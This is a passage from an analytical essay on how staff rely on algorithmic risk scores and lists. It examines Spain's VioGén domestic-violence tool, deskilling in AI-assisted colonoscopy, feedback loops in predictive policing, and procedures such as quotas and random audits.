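Few services can run a trial, but most have computer records of how often staff follow a score. The best-known figure comes from VioGén, the system Spanish police use to judge how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. Officers reportedly accept its risk level about 95% of the time. Critics also cite a review of 98 homicides, in which VioGén had placed 55 of the victims at one of its two lowest levels. Neither figure shows how often officers accepted a risk level they should have known was wrong.

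### From 35 questions to a level of protection

VioGén has run since 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports an attack or a threat, an officer interviews her and fills in a form with 35 questions on matters such as weapons, jealousy, talk of suicide and whether she has tried to leave. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, each sign of danger adds a weight to a total, which determines the risk level. In one version of the form, a total of 21.8 was "low" risk and 21.9 was "medium".

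The developers set the boundaries partly to miss few dangerous cases and partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them.

*Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), from Spain's Interior Ministry, sets out what police must do at each risk level. The measures accumulate, so a woman at high risk also gets those listed for medium and low risk.

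| Level | Routine reassessment | Examples of the protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise within 90 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person |
| Medium | Within 30 days | Occasional checks at her home and workplace, an escort to court if she may be in danger |
| High | Within 7 days | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag |
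| Extreme | Within 72 hours | Permanent protection in person, close monitoring of the man |

An officer who raises a level commits colleagues to more work. A police union told the New York Times, in an investigation that The Star reprinted, that officers in many provinces were overwhelmed. In some places, one officer was responsible for more than 100 women.

### What officers may change

According to the ministry, the officer makes the final decision and may agree or disagree with the system. In practice, she may raise the level if she has evidence of danger that the form doesn't cover, but she may not lower it.

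Officials gave the New York Times the 95% figure without a date. Eticas and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* trace it to a 2014 study. The ministry has since changed the form, the weights and the number of levels, so the figure may be a poor guide to what officers do now. Yet Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites the figure from the Eticas audit as evidence that human oversight has become a formality.

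Eticas also gives the figure in two versions. In one passage, officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, and in another, 95% of officers choose not to alter it. Only the second version would suggest that most officers had stopped using their discretion, because it could mean that 95% of them never raise a level. Under the first, every officer might still raise one level in twenty.

Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that researchers still have no good answers about how officers use the tool.

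### What 95% acceptance hides

The Swedish ambulance trial hid the model's output from some dispatchers, which made it possible to estimate how often the others deferred to it. Spain has no such comparison group, so applying the same calculation to VioGén requires a guess at how often officers would choose the system's risk level unaided, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If they would choose it in 85 of 100 cases, an acceptance rate of 95% means they deferred to the system in 10 of the other 15.

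| Agreement without seeing the level | Would-be disagreements | Share in which officers yield, if they accept 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | None |
| 85% | 15% | Two thirds |
| 60% | 40% | Seven eighths |

The ban on lowering a level makes the figure even harder to interpret. Suppose that in 100 cases, unaided officers would choose VioGén's level in 85, a higher one in 5 and a lower one in 10. If they raise the level in all 5 and keep it in the other 10 because the rules forbid lowering it, the acceptance rate is 95%. The calculation correctly gives two thirds as the share of disagreements in which officers kept VioGén's level, but no officer has deferred to the system's judgement over her own. Now suppose that officers would choose a higher level in all 15 disagreements but raise it in only 5. The acceptance rate is again 95%, but they have left 10 women with less protection than they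 thought necessary.

An officer can also disagree with the calculated level without overriding it. If she thinks a woman is in more danger than the level suggests, she can go back to the form and answer "yes" to a question whose answer is doubtful. The system then calculates a higher level, which she accepts.

Asking officers to record their own level first, at least for a random sample of cases, would supply the missing number. Ujué Agudo, a researcher at the Spanish group Bikolabs, suggested to the New York Times that people should state their decision before seeing the computer's. The records would also show whether officers who disagreed with the computer mostly chose a higher or a lower level.

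The police acceptance rate doesn't cover the courts, which receive the risk level with the police report. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest risk levels and sometimes finds no danger in cases rated medium or high. One refusal and one judge's account aren't enough to show how much the levels influence courts generally.

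### Why 55 of 98 is not an error rate

The New York Times found the 98 cases in reports by a judicial agency, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The ministry counts 247 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment, but it declined to release their levels. The 98 may not be typical of the rest. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which would make the system look much better than the review did.)

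A review that starts with homicides leaves out the women with the same risk levels who survived. Eticas reports that 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in 2021, and 94% in 2015. If the levels were unrelated to the risk of homicide, roughly nine in ten victims should have come from those two levels, but in the review 56% did. The levels therefore seem to be related to that risk, although the reported figures are not enough to show how closely.

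If 56% of all 247 victims and 87% of the 814,000 women in the ministry's count were at the two lowest levels, then very roughly 2 in 10,000 women at those levels were killed, compared with about 10 in 10,000 at the higher ones. The true difference could be much larger or smaller, because a woman's level changes over time and the active cases on one date aren't the same as all the cases since 2007.

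Protection also distorts the comparison. If police guard a woman the system rated at extreme risk and she survives, nobody can tell whether they saved her life or the system had overestimated the danger.

A review's findings also depend on what it counts as a mistake. Lina, the woman in the BBC's report, was rated at medium risk, so her next assessment was due within 30 days. Three weeks after she went to the police, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. A review that looked only for "negligible" and "low" ratings would not count her rating as an error.

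VioGén's main purpose is to predict further violence, most of which isn't fatal. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These rates have the right denominator, but they exclude violence that women didn't report. Judging how well the levels separate safer cases from more dangerous ones would also require the rates for medium, high and extreme risk.

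Even a perfect record of the system's errors wouldn't show how often officers over-relied on it, because over-reliance depends on what the officers knew or could have found out. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022, seven weeks after police accepted her "low" risk level. Her neighbours told the New York Times that police hadn't interviewed them, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble. The police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Better enquiries might have changed the answers on the form, so the main failure may have come before any officer saw the risk level.

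Another woman, Luz, told the newspaper that police repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Some of the officers knew her personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme. The officers who accepted the earlier levels may have had no evidence that those levels were wrong, in which case they weren't over-relying on them.

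### The ministry's defence and the 2025 changes

The ministry argues that VioGén has made women safer. It told the New York Times that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%, and that about 0.03% of the women in the system had been killed after an assessment. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, points out that a woman attacked late at night may meet a young officer with little experience, and that the form can alert him to dangers he wouldn't have recognised.

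Pueyo's argument is plausible, and a common form probably makes officers ask questions they would otherwise forget. The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence. Police protection, court practice and women's willingness to report may all have changed since 2007. If more women now report less serious abuse, the share of cases with a repeat attack could fall without anyone being safer. The ministry has published no comparison that separates VioGén's effect from these other possible causes, though it calls the benefit an incontestable fact.

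The ministry's claim that homicide is too rare to predict accurately is better supported. In 2019, the ministry added a second scale to pick out cases that might end in a killing. Eticas reports a specificity of 0.60 for this scale, which means that it wrongly flags 40% of the women who aren't killed. Among 10,000 women, 3 of whom will be killed, it would wrongly flag about 4,000, far more than police could guard.

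Outsiders can't check much of this. Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted, so Eticas relied on public records and interviews. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the result because it didn't use VioGén's data. That is a fair criticism of the audit's statistics, but Eticas lacked the data because the ministry didn't take up its offer.

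VioGén 2, a new version of the system, has been running since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), and a new police protocol took effect in mid-2025. The ministry says the update adds indicators and recalibrates the calculation to reduce errors. The system still doesn't use machine learning, so its weights and boundaries don't change automatically as new cases come in.

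The protocol abolishes the lowest risk level, *no apreciado* (roughly "not detected"), which the New York Times translates as "negligible". The Interior Ministry acknowledges that some women at this level were later attacked, a few of them seriously, which didn't fit the name. It has divided the new "low" level according to whether court measures are in force. Officers may be less likely to dismiss a case labelled "low" than one labelled "not detected", but nobody seems to have tested this.

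The new name doesn't by itself give women more protection. Eticas reported that police used to reassess low-risk cases every 60 days. Under the 2025 protocol, they have up to 90 days if no court measures are in force, so some women may wait longer. Removing a level may also raise the acceptance rate without any change in how officers think, because they no longer need to override the system to move a woman from the lowest level to "low".

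Other changes deal more directly with the weaknesses in cases like Hemid's. Officers must try to check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum. They have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment. Police also continue to monitor cases in a new "supervised" category for a time before closing them. Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for judgement, but the protocol still allows them only to raise a risk level.

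### What observers see that records miss

To learn why a decision matched a score, researchers have to talk to the person who made the decision, and preferably watch her work. Interviews alone can be misleading; the restaurant inspectors, for example, praised a tool they seldom used.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed hotline workers in Allegheny County, where a software fault had earlier caused a scoring tool to produce wrong scores. Workers' reliance on the tool depended partly on what they knew about a family that wasn't included in the model, what they thought the model could do, and pressure from the organisation. Some felt they shouldn't disagree with the score too often. In adherence records, a decision to follow the score under that pressure would look the same as ordinary agreement.

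The workers also knew that the tool predicted removal from home, but they were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. A worker who closed a high-scoring case might therefore fully accept the prediction, even though her decision would be recorded as an override.

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin compared fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Police and legal staff feared that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. In response, some used the tools as little as they could and others obscured the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools push discretion into less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. An audit of overrides would miss, for example, an officer who changes an answer on a form to get the level she wants.

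Discretion can also move to someone between the model and the person who acts on it. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months with Dutch police who were introducing a model to predict crime. Intelligence officers at first simply passed the model's predictions on to police managers. Later they interpreted the predictions, and eventually they selected among them and substituted their own judgement, partly because neither they nor the managers could see how the model had reached its results.

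This makes it unclear what an adherence rate would measure. Suppose the model's list has 100 places, the intelligence officers replace 30 of them, and patrols visit every place on the list they receive. The patrols' adherence rate is 100%, but only 70% of the visits follow the model. If the patrols found a lot of crime, managers might credit the model for choices the intelligence officers had made. The fieldwork shows how this substitution can develop, but not whether the officers' replacements were better than the places they removed.

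### Watching the work before the model arrives

Observers can also learn what experts contribute before a model is introduced. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied a control room in Wales where a clinician and an allocator decide which patients need a critical care team. The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the two staff send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. A researcher spent over 50 hours getting to know the work and then recorded another 22 hours in detail.

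The list has about 100 calls on a quiet day and as many as 250 on a busy one. Fewer than 50 fit on the screen, and calls change position as information arrives. The two staff speak to each other or to someone outside about once every two minutes. They first decide which calls to open, then which to investigate by listening in or phoning the scene, and finally whether to send a team.

Much of what they know isn't in any database. They remember which hospital is short of beds and which team had an equipment problem that morning, and they know that an ambulance crew's actual equipment may differ from what is recorded. They can also tell when a call has the wrong code. If someone falls and a heavy object lands on top of him, the call-taker may record only the fall, so the code understates the danger of a crush injury. On a call about a choking child, a clinician who hears a baby crying will ask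 whether that is the patient. A model given only the coded calls wouldn't have this private information.

The control room had already tried a simple kind of priority list. Call-takers could flag calls that they thought needed critical care, but they flagged many that didn't and missed many that did. Checking the flags added to the specialists' work without helping them, and the service eventually removed the feature. The observers' account suggests that staff were right to ignore the flags, although an adherence rate, if anyone had kept one, might have made them look stubbornly resistant to advice.

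Staff told the researcher that they would accept an algorithm's help in deciding which calls to open, but not in deciding where to send a team. They can question a colleague's suggestion in a few words, but they expected an algorithm's explanation to be long and hard to challenge. They would also want to check what information it had used, which takes time they don't have. Wilson and colleagues agree that deciding which calls to open is the best place for help, partly because the information used at that step is already in one system.

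That may be right, but a wrong ranking is also hardest to notice at the first step. Once a dispatcher opens a call, she can hear the background noise and ask questions. If the algorithm leads her not to open it, she has only one line of text from which to tell that the ranking is wrong. The ordinary ambulance service still responds to every call, so the patient would lose only specialist care.

The study also shows why adherence rates are hard to compare between days. On quiet shifts, staff open calls that they would have to skip on busy ones. If a future model recommended the same calls on both shifts, adherence would fall on the busy one even if staff trusted the model just as much. But there was no model to observe, so their comments show what help they would accept but not how they would behave after using it for a year.

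### Testimony about Israeli target lists

The most serious allegations of over-reliance on a list concern the Israeli army's operations in Gaza. They rest largely on anonymous testimony, which the army disputes. In *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

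The Israeli army told the Guardian that it doesn't use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting makes the first part of that denial harder to accept but doesn't settle the rest. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists*, published by the Guardian in April 2024, described a 2023 talk by a colonel from an Israeli intelligence unit. He said that the unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find suspected militants from what it knew about others, and that people made the decisions. He gave the talk before the war, so it can't show how carefully officers checked names once the war began.

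The Associated Press, in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (2025), reported an intelligence officer's account of an error he caught. A spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles appeared to incriminate them, but the officer could read the Arabic and noticed that it was a list of students taking an exam. He worried that younger officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions.

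If the testimony to +972 is accurate, the 20-second check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a male target. Officers would then have approved wrong names that better checks might have caught, which would be over-reliance with fatal results. If the army's account is accurate, analysts had other evidence and used it. The approval rate could be close to 100% in either case. Records of which files officers opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence, but the army hasn't published them.

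## Studies over time: lost skill and data shaped by the list

Staff can follow a score at a fairly steady rate for years, as they did in the Swedish ambulance trial, or follow it less often over time, as Virginia's judges seem to have done. Neither trend would show whether staff were getting worse at judging cases without the score, or whether a department's data were becoming less reliable because inspectors had visited only the sites on the list. Both changes could take months or years, and most trials are too short to detect them.

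### How practice fades

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper about physicians, describes a common explanation of lost skill. People who hand a task to a machine get fewer chances to repeat it, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they have learned.

An inspector who works from a list still practises inspecting. She may even get more practice at recognising hazards, since 30% of the listed sites in the hypothetical department have a hazard, compared with 6% of all sites. But she no longer practises choosing sites. If she suspects a warehouse ranked 640th and nobody visits it, she never finds out whether she was right. After a few years she might override the list less often because she has lost confidence, or override it just as often but pick worse sites.

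Software that points out faults during a visit could weaken a different skill, the ability to spot them unaided. Researchers have measured this kind of loss in colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The main comparison uses only examinations done without the software, from about three months before and after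 its introduction.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts:

| Centre | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
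|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these centres may simply have had an unusually good first period.

The patients also changed, which is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including examinations that used the software. Patients examined without it in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether the patient was 60 or older, the researchers still found that the odds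 of detecting an adenoma without the software were 31% lower in the second period. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

The examinations with the software on are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before the software arrived, though chance could explain the difference. The paper cites a review of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the software helped nearly that much in Poland, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were searching less carefully even when it was on.

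Any loss of skill may also have mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, but these were so rare that a sizeable change could have gone unnoticed.

Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said they might also put in less effort. If that is the explanation, their performance might recover soon after they stop using the software.

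### Taking the software away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

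| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once the software is removed.

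That is plausible, but the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors' third phase came an average of 17 months after their first. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones doctors miss when their attention slips.

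Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline. Doctors' skills can change over three years for many reasons, so the software's effect is hard to isolate in this study too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and physicians' reasoning. Its only evidence of lost skill is the Polish study, and Sánchez treats findings from single before-and-after studies as hypotheses that need further testing. The Norwegian trial, which he doesn't include, further weakens the case for a lasting loss.

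Among the field trials described earlier, the Dane County trial came closest to measuring this. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the researchers there tested whether showing the judge a recommendation in one case affected her decisions in later ones. They found no sign of an effect but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect one. They also did not test whether her unaided decisions had become less accurate.

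A department could measure its inspectors' skill by occasionally asking them to rank comparable files without the list. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes similar periodic tests for clinicians. It also explains that comparing heavy and light users of a system can mislead, because people tend to get more help with difficult cases. The heaviest users may therefore perform worse even if the system has done them no harm.

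### Records of only the visited sites

When a department retrains its model, it adds the results of its latest visits to the old data. Inspectors made those visits because of the previous list, so past decisions help to shape the next model, as Liu and colleagues point out. The results also have selective labels, since they cover only visited sites. The department wants to know

Pr(hazard | the site's record)

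but its visits can only tell it

Pr(hazard | the site's record, and someone visited the site)

The two are equal only if, among sites with the same record, those that inspectors visit are as dangerous on average as those they don't. An inspector who uses private information well breaks this condition. Suppose 100 warehouses have identical records and 14 of them are hazardous. Inspectors visit the 20 warehouses whose tenants have sent worrying letters, and find hazards at 10. A model retrained on these visits would estimate a 50% chance of hazard for every warehouse with that record, when the true figure is 14%. Good overrides can therefore make the next list worse, unless the department records why inspectors chose those sites.

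Retraining can correct an overestimated hazard rate but leave an underestimated one in place, because inspectors make more visits to the buildings ranked high. Suppose two types of building are each hazardous 10% of the time, and inspectors visit 20 of each. They happen to find four hazards in the first type and none in the second. (Finding none in 20 would happen about one time in eight.) The retrained model ranks the first type high and the second low. More visits to the first type will gradually bring its estimate down from 20% to about 10%, but if nobody visits the second type again, its estimate will stay at zero.

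How much this matters depends on how a department learns about outcomes. Atlanta trained its model on fires, which are reported whether or not anyone has inspected the building. Chicago's model depends on violations that inspectors find, but the department eventually visits every restaurant. The risk is greatest when inspectors can find a problem only by visiting and they never visit low-ranked sites.

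### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case in which police patrol the districts with the most recorded crime, then add the crimes they discover to the records. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

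Suppose the districts have equal crime, and she discovers a crime on 10% of her patrols in each. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Over the next 100 days, she will patrol A about 60 times and discover about 6 crimes, and patrol B about 40 times and discover about 4. The urn then contains about 66 red balls and 44 black ones, so A still has 60%. The records still show more crime in A, and more patrols will not reliably correct this. If the urn had started with one ball of each colour, early luck would have decided the outcome, and any long-run split of patrols would have been equally likely.

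Now suppose she discovers crimes on 10% of patrols in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls. Ensign and colleagues think each district should get patrols in proportion to its crime, which would give B 52.4%. If x is B's current share of the balls, its expected share of the new ones is

11x ÷ (11x + 10(1 − x))

This is larger than x unless one colour is missing. When B has 50% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones, and when its share reaches 52.4%, it gets 54.8%. B's share therefore tends to keep growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up patrolling only B.

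The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and in the example it would take far too long to matter. Once the urn is large, B's total grows roughly in proportion to A's total raised to the power 1.1. For B to receive 90% of the patrols, A's record would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size. The process is much faster if the districts differ more. It is also much faster if old records drop out, because the urn is then smaller and each new ball changes its proportions more.

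The paper's simulations have both features. They use estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In a 1,000-day simulation, police who counted only the crimes they discovered themselves ended up sending practically every patrol to a district that should have received 56.7% of them.

### Crime that the public reports

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it wherever the officer happens to be. In the model, residents of both districts report crime at the true rate. The long-run result then depends on how much weight the police give to these reports compared with the crimes they discover on patrol. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives these results:

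| Weight on reported crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4%, the correct share |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that public reports can't remove the distortion completely unless the police ignore their own discoveries, but giving reports half the weight removes nearly all of it in this example. This weighting works less well when the districts differ more. For the two Oakland districts in the simulation, the formula gives 59.9% instead of the correct 56.7%.

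These figures are based on the assumption that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime. If people in A are only half as likely to report one, their district will look safer than it is, however the police weight the reports. In the model, a patrol is also equally good at discovering crime in either district and never deters any. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might fail when it does.

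### The correction and the evidence for the loop

Their correction discards a larger share of the crimes discovered in the district that police visit more. When the officer discovers a crime, she draws a second ball and adds the record only if that ball stands for the other district. Suppose she spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and crime is equally common in both. At a 10% discovery rate, she finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. She keeps about a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves about 9 from each. She adds every crime that the public reports, since those reports don't depend on where she was.

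This throws away 82 of her 100 discoveries. She could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B. Survey researchers use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample.

In the simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the true shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial system that uses the times and places of past incidents to predict where crime will occur. Its simulated predictions then varied around the right level but remained noisy.

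Neither version of the correction works for a site with no chance of a visit, because such a site yields no discoveries to keep and the department would have to divide by zero. A department that visits only its top 100 sites would first have to give the others some chance of a visit, for instance by visiting a few at random.

The case for the feedback loop in this paper rests on mathematics and simulation. The Oakland data suggest that police records can misrepresent where crime occurs. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in one district as in another (609 against 7), although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. But the estimates came from health surveys and a simulated population, and patrols are more likely to see drug use in the street than at home. A single set of records also does not show whether a prediction system would widen the gap. A better field test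 would follow a police force that regularly retrains its model and check whether the force's records drift further from an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

### Measuring how users change

Trials of scores and lists usually report one average effect, which can hide changes in how staff use them. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects, which they call global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects. Suppose a department compares four randomly chosen groups of inspectors in month 12 of a trial:

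| Access to scores | Correct decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in month 12 | 80% |
| Throughout | 77% |
| For 11 months, then none in month 12 | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain when inspectors first see the scores, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect is how much their decisions with the scores change after a year's use, 77 − 80 = −3 points. The sum of the two is the global effect, 7 points, which is all that an ordinary trial would measure. The skilling effect compares inspectors who have just lost the scores with those who never had them, 66 − 70 = −4 points, and a negative figure suggests lost skill.

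The habituation effect doesn't explain why the scores became less useful. Inspectors might have begun to accept them without thinking, or to ignore them after too many false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

To estimate all four effects throughout a trial, they propose giving some workers the scores from start to finish and others none. The rest would start or stop using them at staggered times. Many trials instead randomize by case, so the same worker sees scores for some cases and not for others. The Swedish and Dane County trials did this, so the decisions made without scores came from people who were used to seeing them in other cases.

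Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a worker who becomes more inclined to follow the algorithm the more she uses it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the error in the estimated benefit of using it for every case is

−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases in which she sees the recommendation, a the algorithm's accuracy, and b how much constant use would raise her chance of following it. If she sees it in half of her cases, it is right 80% of the time and b is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. She would have followed this fairly accurate algorithm more often, and so made more correct decisions, if she had seen it every time. If false alarms make her trust it less over time, the trial overstates the benefit instead.

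Lost skill would also make the software's benefit look too large, because the software would be compared with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. In the Polish study, doctors using the software did 2.9 points better than doctors working without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than doctors had done before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way. Their own figures support this only weakly, because the patients changed between the two periods.

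Staggered starts and stops require many more workers than most departments have. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing deference, the staggered design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The restaurant pilot had 20 to 30 inspectors. A small department that mainly wants to measure lost skill might still prefer the staggered design, because case-by-case randomisation can't measure it without further assumptions. However, the estimate would be very uncertain.

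The method also assumes that workers don't affect each other's decisions. That would be hard to ensure where inspectors discuss the list and compete for the same visits, so a department might have to assign whole offices to each group, which would require even more staff. The algorithm also has to stay the same throughout, so a department that normally retrains its model every year would have to wait until the trial ended.

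## Procedures that keep expert judgement effective

A department can change its procedures without changing the interface, for instance by setting aside some visits or reviewing past overrides. It can also ask inspectors to judge a site before they see its score, but the veterinary radiologists who had to judge first then ignored nearly all the advice. Most of the other procedures have had little testing in working services, and the case for several is based on arithmetic.

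### Visits for the inspector's own picks

Suppose the department now gets a new batch of 1,000 sites every month and can visit 100 of them. It sends inspectors to the top 90 sites on the list and lets them choose the other ten. This is meant to reduce omission errors, because an inspector with a tenant's letter can act on it without justifying dropping a listed site.

The quota also has her picks replace the lowest-ranked sites on the list, about 10% of which are hazardous, compared with 30% of listed sites overall. If 15% of her picks are hazardous, she will find 18 hazards in 120 picks a year, while the sites they replace would have yielded 12. Typical listed sites would have yielded 36. Even if her picks were no better than chance, the department would find only about 8 fewer hazards a year than the 360 it would find by following the full list.

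The department would need time to learn whether the quota was helping. With 18 hazards in 120 picks, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's hit rate runs from about 9% to 23%, so the department still couldn't be sure that her rate was higher than the 10% rate at the sites her picks replaced.

None of the field trials tested a quota like this, and the closest evidence is mixed. Restaurants that inspectors chose themselves had fewer violations than those the algorithms chose, but tax inspectors in Senegal found more evasion in the cases they chose themselves. It therefore seems sensible to start with a small quota and adjust it to local results. The quota would also give inspectors some practice at choosing sites and finding out whether they were right, though nobody has shown that this preserves the skill.

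### Visits chosen at random

The department could instead spend the ten visits on sites drawn at random from the 900 below the cut-off. This would help it estimate how many hazards the list is missing, which it can't learn from its ordinary records, though it wouldn't help inspectors with their immediate decisions.

| Ten random visits a month | Result over a year |
|---|---|
| Random visits | 120 |
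| Hazards found, if 3.3% of unlisted sites are hazardous | 4 |
| Hazards forgone at the lowest-ranked listed sites | 12 |
| Net loss | 8 hazards, about 2% of the full list's 360 |
| 95% confidence interval for the hazard rate below the cut-off | Roughly 1% to 8% |

It matters that the random visits replace the sites at the bottom of the list, because replacing typical listed sites would result in a net loss of 32 hazards.

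The estimate is rough. The list leaves 10,800 sites unvisited over the year, and a rate of 1% to 8% means about 100 to 900 of them are hazardous. The full list could therefore be catching from 29% to 78% of all hazards.

The figure also helps show whether inspectors should read the files of low-ranked sites. On the earlier assumptions about time and losses, reading them is worthwhile if more than one site in 60 (1.7%) is hazardous. After one year, the interval includes rates above and below that threshold. After two years with 8 hazards in 240 visits, it would narrow to about 1.5% to 6.5%, so reading the files would probably be worthwhile. The random visits would also give every low-ranked site some chance of entering the next model's data.

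Inspectors have to make the random visits even when they look pointless, because if they skip the sites they believe are clean, the sample no longer represents the rest. Ideally they wouldn't know which visits were random, because they might inspect those sites less strictly. The department could also sample more heavily just below the cut-off or where its records are thin, then weight the results to allow for this. In Senegal, about a tenth of desk audits were random.

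Some services don't need random visits because they already collect data on low-priority cases. Chicago eventually inspects every restaurant, and Swedish ambulance crews measure the vital signs of patients who waited as well as those they reached first. In other services, choosing at random whom to protect would be indefensible. Police could still give a random sample of women rated low-risk a second, longer interview, which would take officers' time but wouldn't reduce anyone's protection.

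### Dividing cases between the model and the expert

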